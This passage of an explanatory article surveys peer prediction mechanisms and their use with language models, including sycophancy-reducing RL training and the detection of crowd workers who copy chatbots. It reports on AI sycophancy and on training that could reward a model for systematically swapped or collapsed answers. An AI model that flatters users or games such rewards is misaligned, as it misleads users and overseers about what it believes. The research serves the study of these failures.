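3. For each pair of agents, i and j, and each part, the operator fills in a table with C rows and C columns. The entry in row c and column d is the number of questions to which agent i answered c and agent j answered d.
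4. The operator multiplies the determinants of the two tables. Agent i's payment is the sum of these products over all the other agents: pᵢ = Σ det(M₁) × det(M₂).

For yes-or-no questions, the determinant of a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc. Suppose the twenty hotels fall into two halves of ten, with these counts:

| | First half, Ben: quiet | First half, Ben: noisy | Second half, Ben: quiet | Second half, Ben: noisy |
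|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: quiet** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Ana: noisy** | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The first determinant is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15 and the second is 3 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 10, so each guest earns 15 × 10 = 150 points. If Ana had written "quiet" every time, her "noisy" row would be all zeros in both halves. Each determinant would then be 5 × 0 − 5 × 0 = 0, and she would earn 0 points.

The operator uses two halves because the determinant can be negative. If Ana likes what Ben dislikes, mismatches outnumber matches and both determinants are usually negative, so their product is positive. In Kong's example, determinants of −6 and −4 give a payment of 24. The operator therefore doesn't have to know whether to expect agreement or disagreement. Squaring a single determinant would also remove the sign, but a guest who answered at random would then earn money, because chance alone makes some determinants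 nonzero.

### Why honesty pays whatever the others do

The determinant for n yes-or-no questions averages n(n − 1) times the determinant of the table of probabilities. For Ana and Ben's prior, that is 90 × (0.6 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 9.9 in each half, so honest guests earn about 9.9 × 9.9 ≈ 98 points on average.

If Ana writes "quiet" after a third of her noisy nights, her reporting rule is a table of probabilities with rows (1, 0) and (1/3, 2/3), whose determinant is 2/3. Determinants multiply, so both halves shrink by this factor and her average payment falls to 4/9 of 98, or about 44. The determinant of a reporting rule always lies between −1 and 1, and reaches those limits only if the agent is honest or always swaps the two answers. If Ben misreports too, the determinant of his rule shrinks the payment further, but Ana can't affect that factor, so her best choice is the same whatever he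 does.

Kong calls a mechanism dominantly truthful if it meets two requirements. Honest reporting must give an agent the highest expected payment whatever strategies the others use. It must also pay strictly more than any other strategy, except those that only relabel the answers, if the agent believes that at least one peer with related signals is honest. The second requirement rules out a flat payment. A follow-up, *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021), relaxes it so that honesty only has to pay strictly more than uninformative strategies.

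This appears to contradict Lehmann's statement that payment against peers can at most make honesty an equilibrium, but Kong's dominance is weaker than the kind a sound meter provides. If everyone else's answers are uninformative, Ana earns zero on average whatever she does, so she won't stay at the hotels if doing so takes even a little effort. Kong therefore limits the result to agents who already have their opinions, and notes that no such payment can reward effort when nobody else makes any.

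### The conditions

Four assumptions support Kong's proof:

- There are at least twice as many questions as possible answers.
- The questions are alike and independent, meaning that the same probabilities apply to each and the answer to one gives no hint about another.
- Each agent uses the same reporting rule for every question.
- The agents do not communicate.

The agents can have different beliefs about the probabilities, so the common prior needed on a single question is no longer necessary.

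Each half needs at least C questions, where C is the number of possible answers, because the determinant is otherwise always zero. The determinant is a sum of products of C counts, one from each row, and each question adds to only one count. With fewer than C questions, every product includes a zero. Shannon's mutual information is an equally natural reward, but *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that its logarithms prevent an exactly unbiased estimate from any fixed number of questions.

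The minimum number of questions is enough for the theorem's result about average payments, but it makes individual payments very erratic. With four hotels, two in each half, honest guests would earn a point 5.8% of the time, lose a point 1% of the time and earn nothing the other 93%. An operator who wants to recognise good answerers, or to train a model on the payments, needs many more questions than the theorem requires.

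Kong also proposes using the payments to rank agents. If there are at least three informative agents and their errors are independent given the true answer, agents whose answers are more strongly related to the truth earn more on average, even though nobody knows the truth. A language model that shares its errors with the rest of its panel would rank too high.

### Answers with their names swapped

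The operator cannot tell an honest agent from one who swaps the names of the answers by looking at the determinants. For the two guests, the average payments under the three rules are:

| Ana | Ben | Points for matching | Matching minus chance | Determinants, twenty hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | honest | 0.80 | 0.22 | 98 |
| always "quiet" | always "quiet" | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| swaps the names | swaps the names | 0.80 | 0.22 | 98 |
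| swaps the names | honest | 0.20 | −0.22 | 98 |

*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) proved that no payment rule can avoid this without further knowledge. Suppose the operator thinks Ana and Ben might usually have the same experience, or might usually have opposite ones. Ana's honest reports in the first case produce the same statistics as swapping the names in the second. A rule that pays strictly more for honesty in the first case therefore pays strictly more for swapping in the second, so the operator has to know enough to rule out one of the cases. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule assumes that the guests' experiences are positively correlated, which is why a lone swapper loses 0.22 under it.

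Shnayder and colleagues consider such swapping unlikely to be a problem among people, since it takes coordination and doesn't increase their payment. It matters more if the payment is used as a reward to train a model. If the model's reports initially contradict its signals more often than they match them, training would push it to become consistently wrong, because that would increase its reward. Testing the model on a few questions with known answers would reveal the reversal.

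Zheng and colleagues also describe exactly which reports an operator can elicit by paying for each answer separately, as correlated agreement does. Each true report leads an agent to certain beliefs about the others' answers. For any given frequencies of the others' answers, the beliefs that go with different reports must fall into separate regions with flat boundaries, and the numbers that define those regions must change linearly with the probabilities of the others' answers on the remaining questions. This rules out eliciting some summaries of what agents believe. Suppose two engineers independently inspect a machine and the operator is unsure how accurate they are. Under this kind of payment, the operator can reward each engineer for honestly reporting the probability of every possible number of defects, but not for honestly reporting the average number they expect.

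### Hanson's objection

On the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson called Kong's mechanism a substantial advance but thought it kept the main weakness of its predecessors, which is that it works only if learning the truth is the easiest way for respondents to coordinate their answers. He expected such mechanisms to be useful for producing standard, safe answers, but thought people who want true answers even when unpopular need something closer to a prediction market, where an outcome eventually settles the bets.

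Suppose half of the hotels are on a main road, and that noise inside the rooms has nothing to do with the road. Ana and Ben could use a map to write "noisy" for every hotel on a main road, without visiting any of them. Their reports would always match on the same hotel and match half the time on different ones, for a score of 0.5 instead of 0.22. The determinant mechanism would give them (90 × 0.25)², or about 506 points, five times what honest guests get.

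Kong's proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that Ana's report depends only on her signal and chance. Once she can also see the address, she has two signals, and the operator pays her more for reporting whichever is more closely related to Ben's report. Gao et al., who studied occasional checks by a trusted grader, raised the same concern, that agents may coordinate on something other than what the operator wants to know.

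Dasgupta and Ghosh offer a partial remedy. If there is any chance that a trusted agent answers each question honestly and is right more than half the time, honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium, even if the operator doesn't know who the trusted agents are. This works against constant answers because they earn zero, so even a small chance of meeting an honest peer makes honesty better. The remedy fails against the map unless that chance is large. If Ben is replaced by an honest guest with probability ε and otherwise uses the map, Ana expects 0.5 × (1 − ε) from using the map and 0.22 × ε from honesty, so honesty is better for her only if ε is above 69%. Dasgupta and Ghosh's model excludes the map because it assumes that an agent who makes no effort can only guess.

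Hanson suggests including known "truth speakers" among the agents and waiting for their answers before paying the others. If the operator pays only for agreement with the truth speakers, the map is useless. But this is the occasional checking that Gao et al. recommend, and it doesn't help with questions that no trusted person can answer.

Another approach removes the low-effort signal from the score. An operator who has the same map can sort the hotels into those on a main road and those elsewhere, and compare answers only within each group. Guests who use the map then give the same report for every hotel in a group, so they earn nothing.

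### Detecting workers who paste in a model's answers

*Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to paid workers who label data. Developers use such labels to train language models on human preferences, but a worker can save effort by copying a chatbot's answers. Two workers who copy the same chatbot often agree, so ordinary peer prediction would rate them highly.

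In correlated agreement within groups, the person who posted the task also has a language model label the questions, then groups them by the model's label. Among comments the model labeled toxic, a worker who copies the model writes "toxic" almost every time, so the points for matching another worker's label on the same comment nearly cancel the deductions for matching on different comments. Workers who read carefully earn points because they tend to disagree with the model on the same comments.

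The method resists every form of cheating only if the poster's sample of model answers accounts for nearly all the correlation among the cheaters' answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this condition with five models, including GPT-4, and found that it did not hold, because two answers from the same model remained related even after they grouped the questions by a third answer from that model. When the poster and the cheaters used the same model, two people's labels were more closely related within these groups than a person's label and the model's. This weaker condition is enough to catch workers who copy or guess on some questions, but not those who form an opinion and then blend it with the model's.

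For the main test, Zhang and colleagues used two existing sets of human labels. In one, five workers had labelled each of 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, people had compared 10,461 pairs of model answers. The researchers treated the original workers as honest and replaced some of them with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or usually gave the most common label. The table shows the average probability that a randomly chosen original worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The second column is for a standard statistical model that estimates each worker's accuracy from all the labels.

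| Labels | Plain matching | Statistical model | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred answer | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Grouping made little difference on the comments but a large difference on the preferences, where GPT-4's labels were initially more closely related to an expert's than two experts' labels were to each other. In the least favourable tenth of the simulated crowds, ordinary correlated agreement fell to 0.43 on the preferences, so it tended to rank cheaters above honest workers, while the grouped version stayed at 0.77. When posters labelled only a sample of half the questions, the grouped version still beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one of the combinations of labels and models.

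Real cheaters may behave less predictably than simulated ones, and some of the original workers may have been careless themselves. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the method suits tasks where human judgement is the standard. If the model is much better than the workers, any agreement among workers that the model's answer doesn't explain may come from shared mistakes, which the score would reward.

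The remedy also requires the poster to have a copy of the cheap signal. That is realistic when the respondents are crowd workers, who probably use one of a few popular chatbots. If the poster doesn't know which, Zhang and colleagues propose computing the score for each candidate chatbot and keeping the lowest score. The remedy is harder to apply to a panel of language models, because the operator has no separate sample of the misconceptions that the models share.

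### Language models as the agents

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies Kong's payment to a panel of language models. A generator model proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, and three discriminator models each judge whether it is correct. The discriminators judge eight questions at a time, and each earns the determinant payment against the other two. A learning rule then raises the probability of the judgements that earned high payments, and the procedure repeats for ten rounds. The procedure takes only seconds because it adjusts the models' stored answer probabilities instead of their weights. The output is the majority vote of the discriminators.

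All the models were small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters. Chen and colleagues compared the vote with four other ways of ranking answers, each also followed by a majority vote. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Best of the four other methods | Best single discriminator before the game | Vote after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6 | 90.4 | 91.8 |
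| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0 | 82.9 | 87.0 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 60.0 | 62.7 | 70.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1 | 17.4 | 22.5 |

The paper reports gains of more than 10% over the best competing method on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, or 9 and 11 percentage points respectively. The gains over the best single discriminator are 4 and 8 points. On GPQA, accuracy after the game is still below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

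Most of the improvement came from the weaker discriminators. On ARC-Challenge, two of them rose from 57% and 60% to 86%, while the strongest rose from 83% to 85%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the incentive for truthful reports, but any procedure that moves three discriminators towards a good consensus might do the same. They compare their method with a game in which a generator and a discriminator learn to agree with each other, but not with one in which the three discriminators earn points only for matching, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the determinant.

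The theorem also fits the set-up loosely. Kong assumes that an agent applies one reporting rule to every question, whereas the learning rule adjusts each judgement separately. Chen and colleagues prove that the discriminators settle on honest reporting, but they assume that the models start close to it and stay close. They also assume that the models' judgements are independent given the truth because each model runs separately, but this does not make their errors independent. One discriminator was the same model as the generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and another was also built on a Qwen model. If the discriminators share a misconception, the determinant rewards agreement on it just as it rewards agreement on a fact.

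## The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction on a single question requires the operator to know how the respondents' experiences relate, and the mechanisms for many questions need enough similar questions to infer this from the answers. In a 2004 paper in *Science*, Dražen Prelec introduced the Bayesian truth serum, which requires neither. The operator asks each respondent for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone will answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than the respondents predicted.

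### An information score and a prediction score

For each possible answer k, the operator calculates x̄ₖ, the share of respondents who gave it, and ȳₖ, the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. A respondent who gives answer k and predicts the shares y₁, y₂ and so on receives

log (x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log (yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

The term before the plus sign is the information score, which is positive when the answer is more common than predicted. In an example from Carvalho and Larson's *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2011), 50% of respondents choose an answer and the average prediction is 25%, so the information score is log 2, or 0.69 in natural logarithms. If the average prediction were 75%, the score would be log (2/3), or −0.41.

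The sum after the plus sign, which runs over all possible answers, is the prediction score. It is the logarithmic scoring rule, shifted so that a perfect prediction scores zero and any other prediction scores below zero. Suppose a question has two answers and half the respondents chose each, but everyone predicted 25% for one of them. Everyone's prediction score is then −0.14. The total score is 0.55 for those who chose the surprisingly common answer and −0.55 for the others. Because the operator averages the predictions geometrically, the total scores of all respondents always add to zero.

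### Why honest answers pay

The earlier example of product raters shows why honesty is an equilibrium. The raters still believe that good products give good experiences 80% of the time and bad products 50% of the time, but the operator no longer needs to know these numbers.

A rater who had a bad experience expects 41% of the others to have had one too, while raters who had a good experience expect only 32% to have had a bad one. The panel's average prediction for "bad" must lie between those figures, so she expects "bad" to be more common than the panel predicts. She expects "good" to be less common than the panel predicts, because her estimate is 59% and the average prediction lies between 59% and 68%. Her honest answer is therefore the one she expects to be surprisingly common. Her expectation that others share her experience can be reasonable, because her own experience is evidence about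 theirs. It need not be an error like the false consensus effect, which is psychologists' term for people's habit of overestimating how many others agree with them.

With a large, honest panel, the information scores are:

| Answer | If the product is good | If the product is bad | Expected after a good experience | Expected after a bad experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.19 | −0.24 | 0.02 | −0.12 |
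| "bad" | −0.51 | 0.32 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

A respondent who had a bad experience earns 0.20 more by answering honestly than by lying, compared with 0.02 more under Miller and colleagues' formula with the logarithmic score. In a large panel, her answer barely changes the shares, so she can affect her prediction score almost only through her prediction, and she does best to predict the shares she really expects.

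Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium for any number of possible answers. The expected information score of an honest answer equals the average amount by which learning it would change another respondent's beliefs about the true shares. This amount is never negative. Coordinating can still be worthwhile, as it is when Miller and colleagues' raters fund one another's payments. A panel that agrees on one answer and predicts it with certainty scores zero in total, the same as an honest panel.

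### Small panels

The proof assumes that respondents have a common prior, that those with different answers have different beliefs about the share of respondents giving each answer, and that the panel is large. Carvalho and Larson call the last assumption by far the most demanding. The number of respondents needed depends on the prior, which the operator doesn't know.

*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example in which the mechanism fails with three agents, who each see a "high" or "low" signal. An agent who sees "high" thinks there is a 76% chance that another agent did too. Prelec's formula for small panels leaves two agents out of each count and adds a correction to avoid shares of zero, so with three agents the share of "high" can only be 1/3 or 2/3. Even if the remaining agent reports "high", the share of 2/3 is below the 76%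 that the same agent predicted, so "high" counts as surprisingly rare. An honest agent expects a score of −0.45 and one who lies expects 0.30. With the same prior and a very large panel, the expected scores are 0.19 for honesty and −0.24 for lying.

Their alternative works for any panel of three or more agents. To score an agent, the operator picks two others, a reference agent and a peer.

1. The operator takes the reference agent's prediction for the share of "high" reports.
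2. If the scored agent reported "high", the operator raises this prediction by δ, and otherwise lowers it by δ, where δ is the distance from the prediction to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.
3. The operator scores the result as a forecast of the peer's report with the Brier score.
4. The operator scores the agent's own prediction in the same way and adds the two scores.

The reference agent's prediction reflects only that agent's signal. An agent who saw "high" and then learned the reference agent's signal would think a "high" report more likely than the reference agent predicted. Raising the prediction therefore brings it closer to this belief than lowering it by the same amount. In the example, the agent earns 0.79 from the adjusted prediction by reporting honestly and 0.66 by lying.

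The proof covers only questions with two possible answers, and it still assumes a common prior. Witkowski and Parkes removed that assumption in another paper by asking each agent for a prediction before and after seeing the signal. This method suits product ratings but not opinions people already hold.

The robust version also fixes a problem with Prelec's formula, which uses the logarithmic score and so can penalize a confident wrong prediction without limit. Carvalho and Larson keep the original formula but mix a small, equal weight on every answer into each prediction, so the scores stay finite.

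### The peer truth serum

Some mechanisms spare agents the extra work of predicting other people's answers. The peer truth serum, developed by Boi Faltings and colleagues, uses past reports to measure how surprising an answer is. The operator pays an agent only if the agent's report x matches a peer's, in proportion to 1/R(x), where R(x) is how often others have reported x on similar questions.

For the two hotel guests, R is 30% for "noisy" and 70% for "quiet", so a match on "noisy" pays 3.33 and a match on "quiet" pays 1.43. If Ana heard noise, she earns 2/3 × 3.33 = 2.22 on average by reporting honestly and 1/3 × 1.43 = 0.48 by lying. The mechanism also works for rare events, where plain payment for agreement fails. Suppose 5% of guests hear noise, and a guest who hears it thinks there is a 30% chance that the other guest did too. She earns 0.30/0.05 = 6 on average by reporting honestly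 and 0.70/0.95 = 0.74 by lying.

Honesty is best only if R is close to the true frequencies and an agent's signal raises the chance that a peer reports the same signal, relative to R, more than it raises the chance of any other report. If R stays fixed, the guests can also profit by all writing "noisy" every time, which earns each of them 3.33 per hotel, compared with an average of 1.52 for honesty. If the operator updates R from their reports, the payment for this strategy falls towards 1.

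### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) compares each answer's actual and predicted shares of responses to choose an answer instead of to pay respondents. It selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. McCoy said in an interview reported by RetailWire that only a third of a group of MIT students answered correctly, while the predicted share was 23%. "No" was therefore the surprisingly popular answer. People who know about Harrisburg also know that many others don't, whereas people who have only heard of Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

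Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues prove this by modeling the Philadelphia question and the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which the majority answers correctly. Respondents in the model know how many people would say yes if the answer were yes and how many would if it were no, but they don't know which answer is correct.

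| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who would say yes if yes were true | 95% | 67% |
| Share who would say yes if no were true | 67% | 17% |
| Share who do say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct and surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

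The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels, so no rule that uses only those can get both right. The predictions differ because they lie between the two vote shares that respondents consider possible. The actual share equals one of the two, so the correct answer always gets a larger share than predicted.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 questions where they also measured confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, but that difference was not statistically significant.

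The art prices show how a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter. For a $100,000 work, the average art professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote count includes this shared knowledge once per voter. The rule corrects for this repetition by accepting "expensive" when about a quarter of the professionals vote for it.

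Errors fell by 48% on questions about state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge questions. On most of the general knowledge questions, respondents predicted a nearly even split, which left the rule little chance to overturn a majority. The rule also can't help when the evidence available to respondents is misleading. A respondent can manipulate the result by predicting a low share for a favoured answer, and Prelec and colleagues suggest paying respondents according to their truth serum scores to discourage this. Unlike the prediction markets that Hanson prefers, the rule can handle questions that no outcome will ever settle.

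### Surprisingly likely text

An early test on language models came from Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*. Goel adapted the peer truth serum to a single model choosing among written answers. The score of a response r to a question q is

P(r | q) / P(r | "?")

The method scores each response by dividing the probability the model gives it after the question by its probability after a bare question mark. Suppose the question is which Dutch city houses the government. Amsterdam is better known than The Hague, so a model may prefer it even though The Hague is correct. Dividing by each answer's general probability offsets this advantage. The logarithm of the ratio has the form of the pointwise mutual information between question and answer. The method selects among answers but doesn't reward the model, so it gives no incentive for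 honesty.

Goel used seven models from the GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 families, all long superseded. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, choosing answers by the ratio was 9 to 24 percentage points more accurate than choosing the most probable answer. The seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model gained the most, rising from 34% to 58%. Part of the gain comes from answer length, since long answers have low total probability. Choosing by the average probability per token, or word fragment, already gave the LLaMA-2 models 51% to 55%, and the ratio improved on that by 4 to 7 points.

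TruthfulQA favours any method that avoids the obvious answer, so Goel also tried two sets of everyday reasoning questions. Compared with choosing the most probable answer, accuracy changed by between −1 and +4 points on COPA, which asks about causes and effects, and rose by 5 to 9 points on StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a story.

The ratio did badly where the correct answer was unsurprising. On TruthfulQA's misinformation questions, the right answer is often "I have no comment", which would fit almost any question, and the same LLaMA-2 model's accuracy fell from 75% to 8%. On questions such as whether all real numbers are real numbers, it fell from 86% to 29%.

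### Panels of language models

The surprisingly popular rule needs a minority that knows the answer and knows that it is a minority. A group of models with similar training data may not contain one. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) polled models on five benchmarks whose answers are hard to check. Polling gave no consistent gain in accuracy, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* (2026) reports that models often agree with one another while making the same mistakes.

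*Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (2026) tested several versions of the truth serum and the surprisingly popular rule on 871 code-review questions that four models judged. All were about one point less accurate than majority vote, but the truth-serum versions gave more realistic confidence levels. A smaller test on general knowledge, misconceptions and school science showed the same pattern in accuracy.

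Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, explain one way the rule can fail. They use answers to many questions to estimate how often one model gives an answer when another does, rather than asking the models for predictions. Suppose two models are always right and two guess between two options. When both guessers choose the wrong option, the vote is tied. The rule then picks the wrong answer, because it discounts predictable agreement and the reliable models always agree. Overall, it is right 75% of the time, compared with 87.5% for majority vote with ties broken at random.

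Ai and colleagues prove that this version gives the correct answer a smaller average lead than majority vote does, if the models' errors are independent given the truth. Their inverse rule subtracts the prediction each model would have implied by giving a different answer, so it favours models that usually agree with others. In the example, the rule is always right. With four real models, now several generations old, it scored 73.3% on human preferences between answers, against 72.2% for majority vote, and 90.0% on MMLU, against 89.3%.

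The failure does not rule out predictions that depend on the question. Ai and colleagues' estimates are averages over a set of questions with the options in random order, so they cannot show that a particular question, like the one about Philadelphia, has a popular wrong answer. The inverse rule rates two models that agree because they share errors as highly as two models that agree because they are right.

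### The truth serum as a training reward

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, August 2026) used the truth serum to train models, aiming to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

Mytsyk and colleagues train with group relative policy optimization, which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. They use a group of 64 responses as the panel. Each prompt contains a true-or-false question and a statement of the user's opinion. Each response gives an answer and predicts, from 0 to 100, the percentage of people who will answer "true". The reward is the truth-serum score with equal weight on its two parts, so the average reward in a group is zero.

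Suppose the user thinks the answer is "true", and 40 of the 64 responses agree while 24 say "false". If every response predicted 80% for "true", the information score is log(0.375/0.20) = 0.63 for "false" and log(0.625/0.80) = −0.25 for "true". Every response loses the same 0.08 for its prediction, so training makes "false" more likely. If every response had predicted 50%, "true" would be surprisingly common and training would increase sycophancy instead.

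Mytsyk and colleagues model each response as an independent draw from the model's beliefs, except that a sycophantic response gives the user's view instead. All the responses come from one model and one prompt, so they share a prior, which the operator doesn't need to know. The incentive still depends on the group's answers being hard to predict, because if every response predicted the share of responses giving each answer exactly, every information score would be zero. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that the model has the prompt but not the resulting answer frequencies when it generates a response. They also vary the role assigned in the prompt, such as a school teacher, to keep those frequencies hard to predict.

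They prove three results:

- Whatever answer a response gives, its best prediction is its honest expectation of the group's answers.
- In a large enough group, a sycophantic answer earns less on average than an honest one, both among honest responses and in a group where any fraction is sycophantic.
- A group that agrees on some other rule for answering cannot earn a higher information score than an honest group. Always repeating the user's view earns zero, but always stating the opposite of one's belief earns as much as honesty.

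These results concern rewards, and Mytsyk and colleagues do not prove that training reduces sycophancy. "Honest" here means faithful to the model's own belief, so the reward preserves the model's mistaken beliefs.

### Results on small models

The main experiment trained SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, on 800 questions and tested it on 100 others. Sycophancy, the share of questions on which the answer changes when the prompt includes the user's opinion, fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% with the opinion in the prompt and fell by 2 points without it. The table compares other rewards on the same test, in percentage points.

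| Reward | Change in sycophancy | Change in accuracy with the user's opinion present |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Correct answers, from an answer key | −18 | +17 |
| Peer truth serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust truth serum | +11 | −13 |
| Robust truth serum with a fixed total budget | 0 | −5 |

The full truth serum did about as well as an answer key. But the prediction score alone did nearly as well, even though it does not depend on the answer a response gives. Mytsyk and colleagues' theory cannot explain this. They suggest that the prompt itself may discourage agreement with the user, because it tells the model that surprisingly common answers score higher. Another possibility is that responses in the majority also make better predictions.

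The robust truth serum has the strongest guarantee for small groups, but neither version of it reduced sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that rewarding rarer answers more matters most in this kind of training, since only the truth serum and the peer truth serum do so. They also note that the robust score is much noisier because it relies on two other responses instead of all 64, which alone might explain the failure.

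The effect was smaller on other models of similar size. On the same test, sycophancy fell by 9 points for Phi-3 but rose by a statistically insignificant 1 to 3 points for Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. In a test where a user pushes back over five turns, all five models held their position 0.2 to 1.0 turns longer on average, and the increase was statistically significant for three of them.

Where correct answers exist, training on them still takes less computation. Fine-tuning SmolLM3 on synthetic examples with correct answers reduced sycophancy to 1% with about one eightieth as much computation. Each experiment ran only once, so some of the smaller differences between rewards may be due to chance.

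### When answers collapse before predictions

Two runs ended with a model that gave the same answer to every question. One was SmolLM3 trained on the information score alone, and the other was Phi-3 trained on the full truth serum.

The collapse comes from a gap between answers and predictions. Suppose 60 of the 64 responses answer "true" while the predictions still average 70%. "True" is then more common than predicted and earns log (0.94/0.70) = 0.29, while the four dissenting responses get log (0.06/0.30) = −1.57. Training makes "true" still more likely. Once all 64 responses answer "true" and predict 100%, every reward is zero and nothing pushes the model away from that answer. Without the prediction score, nothing corrects the predictions as the answers shift, but the Phi-3 run shows that including it doesn't always prevent the collapse.

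A milder version of the problem appeared in four of the five SmolLM3 runs that used truth-serum scores. Sycophancy rose early in training and then fell. Mytsyk and colleagues had expected this, because the information score can favour sycophantic answers until the predictions become accurate. They did each run only once, so they could not rule out chance.

The final version is chosen for low sycophancy, and a collapsed model has zero sycophancy because its answer never changes when the user states an opinion. Only its accuracy, about 50% on a balanced set of questions, shows the collapse. For Phi-3, Mytsyk and colleagues consulted the answer key and chose an earlier version by hand, which had 8% sycophancy and 84% accuracy when the user's opinion was present.

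They propose detecting collapse without an answer key by checking whether a model's answers still vary across questions. This would catch a model that says "true" to everything, but not a misconception about a single question, where all 64 responses give the same wrong answer and predict that the others will too. Each response then scores zero, so training does not change the answer.

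## Ranking language models by how well their answers predict each other

The mechanisms in the previous sections work with short answers, such as "noisy" or "true", because the operator has to count how often each one occurs. Language models mostly write longer answers, and two honest ones are almost never identical. But a language model can estimate how probable one text is given another, which makes peer prediction possible for longer answers too.

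### Scoring written reviews

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to reviews of scientific papers. It adapted Miller and colleagues' mechanism, which requires the operator to know how the raters' experiences relate, by having a language model estimate that relationship. The operator uses the model to estimate the probability of a second reviewer's text given the first review, then pays the first reviewer the logarithm of that probability.

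Two reviews can resemble each other just because they summarise the same paper or share a style, so Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite every review in a standard form before scoring it. In a second version, the predicting model also sees the paper's abstract, so a review that only paraphrases the abstract doesn't improve the prediction. Zhang and colleagues similarly group questions by a chatbot's label to remove low-effort agreement among crowd workers.

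The main test used 911 reviews of 300 papers from the 2020 round of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, when few reviewers could have used a chatbot. In each of 500 comparisons, the researchers scored one human review against another of the same paper. They then replaced the scored review with one by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and scored that.

| Predicting model sees the abstract | Replacement | Average fall in score | Standard deviation | Human review ahead in about |
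|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 19.3 | 70% of cases |
| No | GPT-4 | 2.9 | 20.5 | 56% |
| Yes | GPT-3.5 | 9.2 | 14.2 | 74% |
| Yes | GPT-4 | 5.4 | 14.7 | 64% |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it if the differences are normally distributed, which they roughly were. All four drops in score are statistically significant, so the score separates human, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reviews over hundreds of papers, but it is weak evidence about any single review. On Yelp's restaurant reviews, which are shorter, deleting every other sentence lowered the score so little that the change was not reliably detectable with one of the two ways of calculating it.

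Lu and colleagues assumed that the human reviews were better than GPT-4's and did not have anyone rate the reviews. They also did not test reviewers who try to exploit the score. They prove that careful and honest reviewing is an approximate equilibrium if the model's forecasts are close to the true probabilities, which they call a strong assumption.

### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen use a similar score to rank and train language models. In slides on the work, Qiu and colleagues explain the idea with a puzzle that asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The answer is four, because the ratio of the radii gives three turns and following the curve adds one more. The common mistake is to answer three. The puzzle appeared in 1982 in the SAT, the American college admission test, and the test's answer was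 wrong. As with the Philadelphia question, people who know the correct answer can also predict the common mistake, so better reasoners make better predictions.

Rewarding participants for their predictions doesn't make them answer honestly, though, because a participant could predict the others' answers carefully and still answer the question at random. Qiu and colleagues therefore ask participants only for answers and leave the predictions to a separate model, the expert, which may be much weaker. For each question, the operator picks one participant as the source, whose answer it will score, and another as the target. The source's score is the logarithm of the probability that the expert gives the target's answer after reading the source's answer, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave before.

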